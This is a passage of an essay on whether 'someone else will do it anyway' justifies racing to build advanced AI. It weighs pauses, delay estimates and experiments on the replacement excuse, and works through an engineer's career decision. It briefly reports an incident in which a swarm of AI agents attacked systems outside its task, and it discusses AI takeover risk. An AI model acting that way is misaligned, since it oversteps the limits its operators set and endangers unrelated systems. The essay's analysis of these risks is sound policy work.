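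How much it matters who builds first depends on what goes wrong. If companies can control a superintelligent AI, it matters a great deal whether the government with power over it is democratic. If nobody can control it, the builder's nationality hardly matters, and the relevant difference is between an American lab's precautions and a Chinese lab's. Someone who is mainly worried about losing control therefore can't justify building first by pointing to the difference between democracy and dictatorship. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that a race leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

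Chinese companies would probably build comparable systems in time if American companies did not, but part of their speed comes from American work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less capable models to copy and worse methods to steal. Chinese companies would then slow down too, so the gap would close more slowly than if they kept their current pace.

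The United States may also have room to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that its real advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months of research. As AI takes over more of the research, that computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments, so the United States could slow down and still move faster later. Parrack notes that this could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs apart, if export controls broke down, or if the United States lost its lead by accident. The case for slowing down therefore depends partly on keeping chips out of China.

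Lifland would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. The main reason to try restraint here is how China might respond to it. Nobody knows what that response would be, and the United States won't find out unless it slows down.

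Even if the argument about China is sound, it supports only a lead for the United States as a whole. It gives Anthropic no reason to beat OpenAI, or OpenAI to beat Google. An American company that speeds up to pass another may slightly increase the lead over China, but it also gives Chinese companies a better model to copy.

Vitalik Buterin also objects to the form of the argument. Borrowing a distinction from Scott Alexander's older essays, he prefers methods that work better for people who are in the right, such as honest debate, to methods that work equally well for anyone. "We are the good guys, so we must get there first" works equally well for anyone, since a Chinese lab that distrusts American power can use it just as sincerely. When both sides act on the argument, they race each other and at least one of them is mistaken, though the objection doesn't prove that they are equally trustworthy.

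### What six weeks bought

In his two essays, Amodei tried to combine staying ahead with slowing down. In the first, from September 2026, he gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to its task in the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

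He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the time. The models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He wrote that today's models are far more informative. How the time would be used is the right question to ask about a delay, but his answer covers only technical research. Governments could have used extra years to write laws and negotiate with each other, whatever the models were like.

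The essay proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, limits on the pace of progress that democratic governments and companies agree on, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the first alone. The second essay, on 30 November, set out principles for a law and announced the delay to the company's next model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone training further if necessary.

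Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has estimated how long these measures would delay AI from reaching dangerous levels. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a stricter rule, which would let companies use no more than 15% of their computing power for capabilities research from January 2027.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Until what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
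| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| The same | About 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| The same | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
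| The same | 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

The first row gives little support to the no-difference form. Anthropic postponed one training run for six weeks while its rivals carried on, and the world gained only two or three days. The gain is small largely because the rest of Anthropic's research and development continued, and much of that work will make the next model better when training begins. The estimate would probably be small even if Anthropic had no competitors, so we can infer almost nothing about s from it. Lifland also thinks the model understates the delay slightly.

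To measure replacement by rivals, you would have to look at what happens when a company stops all its capabilities research. Suppose the leader stops for six weeks while the next company, two weeks behind, continues at its old pace. The frontier stands still for two weeks, until the second company reaches it, and then advances again, so replacement cancels four of the six weeks of delay. If the second company is three months behind, the leader restarts before anyone catches up, and the frontier is delayed by the full six weeks.

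The delay could still be worthwhile even though the figure is small. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training, and it could do that without changing when dangerous AI arrives. The figure is also consistent with Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a close race, because he was talking about a company's position against competitors, which depends on when it has a new model to sell.

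The 14-day wait delays progress more because it applies to every new model. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the lost time accumulates and later milestones are delayed more than earlier ones. Gould and Bostock's figures are in line with Lifland's after allowing for the later milestone they use, but they aren't independent confirmation because they come from the AI Futures Project's own model. If that model is wrong about how quickly AI speeds up research, both sets of estimates are wrong.

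Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates a total gain of 84 days (6 × 14). This assumes that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and that development pauses completely during each 14-day wait. He meant this as a generous figure, and Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as large because researchers keep working with the previous model.

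The longer wait also affects the argument about China. If all the American companies waited 60 to 90 days, and AI able to do most white-collar work arrived 3.5 to 5 months later as a result, they would still be one to 2.5 months ahead of a Chinese follower that was six months behind and didn't slow down. That margin is uncomfortable, but with a lead of 12 months it would be at least seven. By Amodei's own estimate of the gap, the proposal he wants governments to impose would delay the American companies by less than their lead, whereas the year's delay from Larsen and Dean's limit might use up all of it unless China slowed down too.

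Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too little time to prevent an AI takeover, and want people to use it to reach a more durable agreement. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate limits on computing power as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A limit slows research immediately, while a waiting period matters more as AI does more of the research.

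### Stopping alone

Häggström compares the race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes to slow down when he ought to stop the car. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and others will do the same.

On the other side, Decker argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that only a company with a lead can afford expensive precautions, and that if the leaders paused now, those behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The company Mechanize sponsored the post, but Decker says his views are independent of it. His argument agrees with the 2016 race model, in which the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead.

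But a lead makes AI safer only if it is long enough and the company spends it on safety. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend when the time comes, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. A month's lead is useful if the remaining safety problems take weeks to solve. If they take years, the company will run out of time with most of them unsolved, and it will have helped set a faster pace. Decker is less worried about this because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years.

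Alexander and his critics have used analogies to argue about the same choice. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander, who argues that war is evil, but we wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. Similarly, nuclear weapons are dangerous, but he thinks no country should give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs. If a global pause on AI proves impossible, Alexander would like a pause among the most careful companies.

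Pace answers with the example of a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy. A government that had defeated the cartels would arrest the militia too. In another example, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device on the grounds that a competitor is building one and its own staff are more upstanding than the competitor's.

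The analogies differ mainly in the size of the quality gap. It matters greatly which side wins in Ukraine, because a Ukrainian victory doesn't threaten to kill everybody. A doomsday device is nearly as bad whoever builds it. Alexander's comparisons fit better if Anthropic's AI would carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and a rival's 40%, while Pace's fit better if the figures are 35% and 40%. People who agree that Anthropic has good intentions can still disagree about the size of the gap, because it depends on whether good intentions are enough to make such an AI safe.

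Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander has argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, invite others to join, and resume if they didn't. It would risk some of its lead without surrendering.

Dearnaley's figures show how much difference this makes. With three evenly matched companies, the risk is about 33%. If Anthropic stops for good and the others don't, it is 40%. If a joint halt would reduce the risk to 10%, stopping for good is worthwhile only if the chance that the others join is above 22%. If Anthropic instead stops for a few weeks, and its chance of finishing first falls from a third to a quarter, the risk without the others joining is only 35%. A 7% chance that they join is then enough to make stopping worthwhile.

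A company could also offer to pause on condition that its rivals do so first. Irving argues that this isn't always easier to arrange than pausing first, even though it seems to sacrifice even less. The company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behavior, and companies seldom act on such evidence. If it pauses first, it can do so on its own terms, without agreeing with anyone on what counts as a pause. It would still have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others had followed, so it would help to decide before pausing how long to wait and what evidence to accept.

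## Checking whether the argument is serving as an excuse

Most people who use a replaceability argument have something to gain from it. An engineer who accepts it can take the salary, and a company that accepts it can release its model. This is a reason to check the argument more carefully than one for giving something up, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Economists call it the replacement excuse when people use "if I don't, someone else will" to justify a self-interested act. Several have run experiments to test whether people behave worse when the excuse is available.

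### A mouse for ten euros

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse die. According to a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), laboratories no longer needed these mice and would have killed them all, so the experiment saved many hundreds of them.

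When people decided alone, 45.9% let a mouse die for €10. Others bargained in a market, where a buyer and a seller had €20 to divide and a mouse died if they agreed on a split. When the market had several buyers and sellers, 75.9% were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less. Falk suggested that people in such a market can tell themselves that someone else will trade if they don't.

That excuse probably explains little of the difference. *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2014) reports that the figure was already 72.2% when people bargained in pairs. Either member of a pair could save the mouse by refusing to deal, and nobody else could take their place, yet people behaved almost as badly as in the larger market. The paper also objects that about the same share of mice died whether people decided alone (45.9%) or in pairs (47.7%), and that deciding alone differed from the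 market in several ways. For example, people who decided alone chose once, while those in the market bargained for ten rounds.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) tested whether the number of times people made a decision affected what they chose. The 404 participants chose between taking money for themselves and having the experimenters pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Among people who decided once, 41.2% outside the market and 41.8% in it would give up the surgery for 10 Swiss francs or less. Among people who decided ten times, the figures were 69.4% and 74.5%, and the gap between those two could be due to chance. So people looked worse because they decided more times, whether or not they were in a market.

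They didn't get steadily worse, though. The ten-round figures include anyone who accepted 10 francs or less even once. Outside the market, about 60% of people changed their price between rounds. Of these, 89.5% accepted 10 francs or less at least once, but only 42.1% did so in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one decent choice as permission for a worse one later.

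### When one person is enough

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested replaceability more directly. Each of 128 people, in groups of eight, could take €10 or refuse it. If even one member of a group took the money, eight mice died. In these groups 58.6% took it, compared with 46.0% of 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse. (These were apparently the same 124 people as in the 2013 study, since the number and the result match.) Every group had at least one member who took the money, so all the mice died.

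A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled everybody's donation, 58.3% kept the money. When the groups learned what had happened and chose again, that share rose by 12.5 percentage points. The share hardly changed among people who decided alone both times.

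In both experiments, people who thought their choice was unlikely to matter were more likely to take the money. But this belief wasn't self-deception. If 58.6% of people take the money, the chance that the other seven members of a group all refuse is 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%, so s was about 0.998. If anything, people overestimated the chance that their choice would matter. Falk and colleagues also asked 87 people who had no money at stake in the choice to estimate this chance for the charity game, and paid them for accuracy. Their average estimate was close to the participants'.

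The participants were therefore acting on a sound no-difference argument, at least if only consequences matter. As with the ten developers, they could still have saved the mice by all refusing.

In another version of the charity game, people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had taken the money, about 95% of those who followed took it too. They did no further harm, because the donation was already lost. A developer whose rival has just released a dangerous model may still do further harm, because its own model may bring a separate risk of losing control.

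### Trading against one's own standards

In Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), five buyers and five sellers traded with one another, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. The buyer and seller shared €3.80 from the most profitable trades and €0.20 from the least profitable. Each person could make one trade in the first market and three in the second. In the third, anybody could make all 15 trades, so no one could prevent a trade by staying out.

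In the third market, 83% tried to trade for tiny gains, compared with 16% and 32% in the markets with limits. The number of trades was about what one would expect from people who cared nothing about the vaccines.

A few callous traders alone could have produced this result, since nothing limited how much they traded. To rule that out, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups of people with moderate concern for the donations and told them how the groups had been chosen. These groups traded just as much. In other sessions, traders learned how active people had been in an earlier market, and those led to expect more activity traded more themselves. If AI staff respond similarly, executives make the race harder to stop when they call it unstoppable.

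Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets. The excuse changed what they did much more than what they thought was right. So an engineer who feels uneasy about a job may still be using an excuse to do it.

An earlier version of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues also reports that traders underestimated one another's morals, because they saw how much the others traded and didn't allow enough for how the market had encouraged it. An employee who sees colleagues carrying on with capabilities work could make the same mistake and conclude that nobody else minds, though the colleagues Coxon talked to before resigning minded a good deal. The employee would then set s too high.

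A clear social norm may weaken the excuse, but the evidence is mixed. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 draft, reported in its abstract that people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) say only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse's effect. Ziegler's traders agreed that trading was inappropriate and did it anyway. Either way, people in AI safety openly disagree about working at a frontier lab, so there is hardly a clear norm to restrain anyone.

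Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tried giving people the excuse. They asked 2,369 adults in Germany to choose between cheaper products and cleaner ones, such as an €85 flight and a €110 train from Munich to Paris. The purchases were imaginary, but one choice had real consequences for a random fifth of participants. Those in this group who had chosen the cheaper product received the price difference, and for the rest the researchers paid to cut carbon emissions elsewhere.

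Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. This raised the share who chose to fly by 5.5 percentage points. The effect on buying an ordinary cotton T-shirt was about as large but less certain, and there was no clear effect on buying apples from New Zealand. These results are preliminary. The excuse was also irrelevant to the only real consequence, the emissions cut that a participant gave up, because s was zero for that cut and nobody else's choice could bring it back.

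Other participants read that their seat might stay empty if they didn't fly. Reading this raised the share who chose to fly by 12.1 percentage points, even though it is nearly the opposite claim.

### From students to AI staff

The experiments show that some people behave worse when others could take their place. They can't show how many people at AI labs use the argument as an excuse, or whether a particular engineer's version of it is wrong.

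The effects were also moderate in some experiments. In the mouse groups, the difference was 12.6 percentage points, or about one person in eight. Most participants would probably have made the same choice without the excuse, and the same may be true of people who join labs. But this comparison could understate the effect, because the groups were deciding about eight mice instead of one. Falk and colleagues estimate from a model that only 8.9% would have let eight mice die for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone.

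Most participants in the mouse experiments were students playing for small sums. An AI researcher may be choosing between salaries that differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a much stronger temptation. A researcher's choice is also more public. Nobody else found out what a participant had chosen, but a researcher's friends know about the job and may admire it or disapprove. Unlike the participants, a researcher can also organise colleagues, do the job differently from a replacement, or work on something useful elsewhere.

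Executives' situation is even less like the laboratory, because they can try to change what others do by offering to stop if others stop, or by asking for a law. Falk and colleagues give two examples of powerful people using the argument. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer of the energy company Enron, helped to hide its losses before its collapse in 2001 and later went to prison. He has since said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, used the someone-worse form of the argument to defend selling arms to Saudi Arabia, telling Parliament that other Western countries would happily take over the sales with far fewer scruples. He may have been right, but Britain could have tested his claim only by stopping the sales.

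### Why this argument is easy to bend

Bengio's letter to lab staff describes his own motivated reasoning. For a long time, he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time, which he calls "believing what I needed to believe". This lasted until ChatGPT came out and he realised how far the field had advanced.

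Bengio assumed that other people would do the safety work. That is also a claim about replacement, and it was convenient because it let him carry on with work he loved. He doesn't say that he excused his research on the grounds that others would have done it anyway. He is looking back several years, in a letter meant to persuade people to leave their jobs, so he may remember his reasoning as neater than it was. But the admission is more believable because it doesn't flatter him.

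Replaceability arguments are especially easy to distort because nobody sees the counterfactual. An engineer who takes a job never finds out who would otherwise have had it, how long the lab would have searched, or how good that person's work would have been. An engineer who wrongly sets s at 0.9 can therefore go on believing it for a whole career.

The person who gains from the argument usually also makes the estimate. The engineer in the earlier example needs s to be above 0.8, which is the top of Todd's range for ordinary jobs. That should make the engineer hesitate, but someone who wants the job can easily find a reason to say 0.85. Other people may not object, since Wu and Gerstenberg found that people tend to hold someone a little less responsible if they are replaceable.

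People who overestimate s can collect at a lab even if nobody is biased. Suppose 100 engineers each estimate s, the true value is 0.6, and their errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 16 of them will estimate s at above 0.8 and take the job, and all 16 will have overestimated it by at least 0.2. If a new recruit asks them whether the argument is sound, they will all sincerely say yes.

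People can also make the argument again whenever it fails. If one rival slows down, there is usually another, and if this model doesn't seem worth the risk, the next one may. A company that is holding back a dangerous model has to reject the argument every time it comes up, because accepting it once is enough to release the model. If the argument comes up every month and the company has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting it each time, the chance that it does so within a year is 72%. The lapses that Bartling and colleagues found over ten rounds suggest this worry is realistic.

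None of this shows that the argument is false in a given case. A well-paid engineer can be right about s.

### Checks

The most useful check is to write down s and the lag before deciding, along with an event that would show whether you were right. A researcher who holds back a method might write that there is a 90% chance that another group will publish an equivalent within six months. The researcher can score this with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If another group publishes in time, the score is 0.01, which is very good. If nobody does, it is 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 from a forecast of 50%. If only six of ten such forecasts come true, the researcher should say 60% next time.

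You can directly check a forecast that someone else would do the work only if you refuse, because if you take the job, you never see what would have happened if you had refused. You then have to rely on similar cases, such as how long the lab took to fill comparable posts and how much of the work continued in the meantime. A company can likewise check its past predictions about when rivals would match its models, but it should exclude cases in which the rival learned from the company's release.

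Another check is to ask someone with no stake in the answer for an estimate. In the charity experiment, uninvolved people gave similar estimates to the participants, so a large gap between your figure and an outsider's is a warning sign. Colleagues who have already accepted the argument are a poor choice, as is anyone trying to recruit you away. The outsider should see the facts but not your estimate or preference. They will know less than you, so you may have good reason to depart from their figure, but you should be able to name the fact they were missing.

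The value of s you settle on should also apply to the good you claim, unless you have evidence that the good is harder to replace. Bengio's old assumption is worth testing this way too. Someone who believes that others would do the capabilities work anyway, and that others will take care of safety, has concluded that their own work hardly matters. They may still want the job for the money or because it interests them, but they can't claim to be doing it to help.

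You should also name what would make you stop. One way to start is to imagine learning that the opposite was true, as the two groups of German travellers in effect did. Suppose you have justified a harmful job by saying that the lab would fill it at once, and you then learn that it would stay empty. If your next thought is that the lab badly needs you, replaceability was never your reason. (This test is no use for a job that you think does good overall, because a low s really does make such a job more worth taking.)

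A stopping condition, like the trigger in a company's safety rules, should be something other people can check, such as the lab releasing a model before the outside evaluators have finished. It helps to give a friend a written copy of the condition, because people easily find new reasons to stay, as most of Rotblat's colleagues did.

Finally, it helps to support rules that would take the excuse away. Rules can matter more than the character of the people under them. In the mouse experiment, one person was enough to kill the mice. If all eight had needed to agree and 58.6% had still chosen to kill, the mice would have died in only 1.4% of groups. People might choose more carelessly if they expected someone else to block the killing, but even if 83% chose it, the mice would have died in about 23% of groups instead of all of them. Similarly, a lab depends less on each reviewer's courage if any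 one of its eight safety reviewers can block a release than if most of them must object.

Ziegler and colleagues point out that the case for regulating a market is stronger if the traders themselves think their own conduct is inappropriate. By the same reasoning, someone who takes part in a race only because others would carry on without them should welcome a rule that binds everyone, even if it would reduce the value of their shares.

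Leaders can also compare what they say to different audiences. According to Bengio, Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council in autumn 2026 that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio replies that the chief executives of the big labs don't act as if they believe it. A leader who tells diplomats there is a choice shouldn't tell staff that the race will happen whatever they do.

### An engineer decides whether to stay

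Suppose an engineer who trains models at a frontier lab is deciding whether to stay another year. She thinks she would do 8 units of harm and a replacement would do 10. She would also do 3 units of safety work on the side, and a replacement would do 2. An outside job would be worth 2 units, after allowing for whoever else might take it.

She first sets s at 0.9. If she leaves, the harm is 0.9 × 10 = 9 units, and if she stays, she does 8, so staying prevents 1 unit. She counts her safety work in full, which brings the total benefit of staying to 4 units, twice the value of the outside job.

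Then she looks at what happened when two colleagues left. In one case, the rest of the team did about half of the missing work for five months, until a successor arrived. In the other, no successor arrived, and the team did about half of the work for the whole year. Over a year, s was about 0.79 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, or 0.65 on average. She describes both cases to a friend who works in a hospital, without mentioning her own estimate, and the friend says 0.6. The engineer knows that the lab has since hired more recruiters, so she settles on 0.7.

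Staying now adds 1 unit of harm instead of preventing one. With the same s, her safety work is worth 3 − (0.7 × 2) = 1.6 units. Staying is therefore worth 0.6 units in total, which is less than the outside job.

When she tells her manager, he offers her a full-time safety post that has been open for eight months. She would do 6 units of good there and the next candidate 5. Because the post has been hard to fill, she puts s at 0.3, which makes the move worth 4.5 units. She would leave her old post either way, so what happens to it doesn't affect the comparison. She takes the safety job.

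She also writes down that she will leave if the lab moves her back to training models for more than a month, and sends a copy to her friend. When the government asks for comments on a law that would limit how fast every lab can train new models, she writes in support, even though it would probably lower the value of her shares. In a year she can check whether the lab has filled her old post and how long it took.

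### Refusing in order to feel clean

People can also misuse the argument in the opposite direction. Someone who wants nothing to do with a frontier lab may tell themselves that the lab could never replace them, because they like to think their refusal protects the world. The experiments suggest that this mistake is common. Almost everyone in the charity groups overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome. When people chose in turn, those who went first put the chance that all seven others would give up the money at 31% on average. Of the 17 who gave it up themselves, only two were in groups where the donation survived.

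In the mouse groups, 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice wouldn't matter still turned down the €10, and the mice died anyway. Falk and colleagues think most of them were following a moral rule, though some may have misunderstood the game. The experiment can't distinguish people who sincerely hold such a rule from people who want to feel innocent.

Refusing a job at a lab can do harm. In the earlier worked decision, a safety researcher's job at a lab was worth 5.5 units when s was 0.3. If the best outside job is worth only 3, turning the lab down loses 2.5 units of good, and the loss may fall on people who never hear of the decision. The researcher may still have a reason of integrity to refuse, as Williams thought George did. In that case, they should say that they won't do this kind of work, rather than claim that refusing will slow anything down.

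The same checks apply to a refusal. The researcher can write down how long they expect the post to stay empty, and check a few months later whether they were right. They can ask whether they would still refuse if nobody found out, and what they will do with the time instead. They should also be able to name an offer they would accept, such as a post with a guaranteed share of the lab's computing power and the right to publish what they find.
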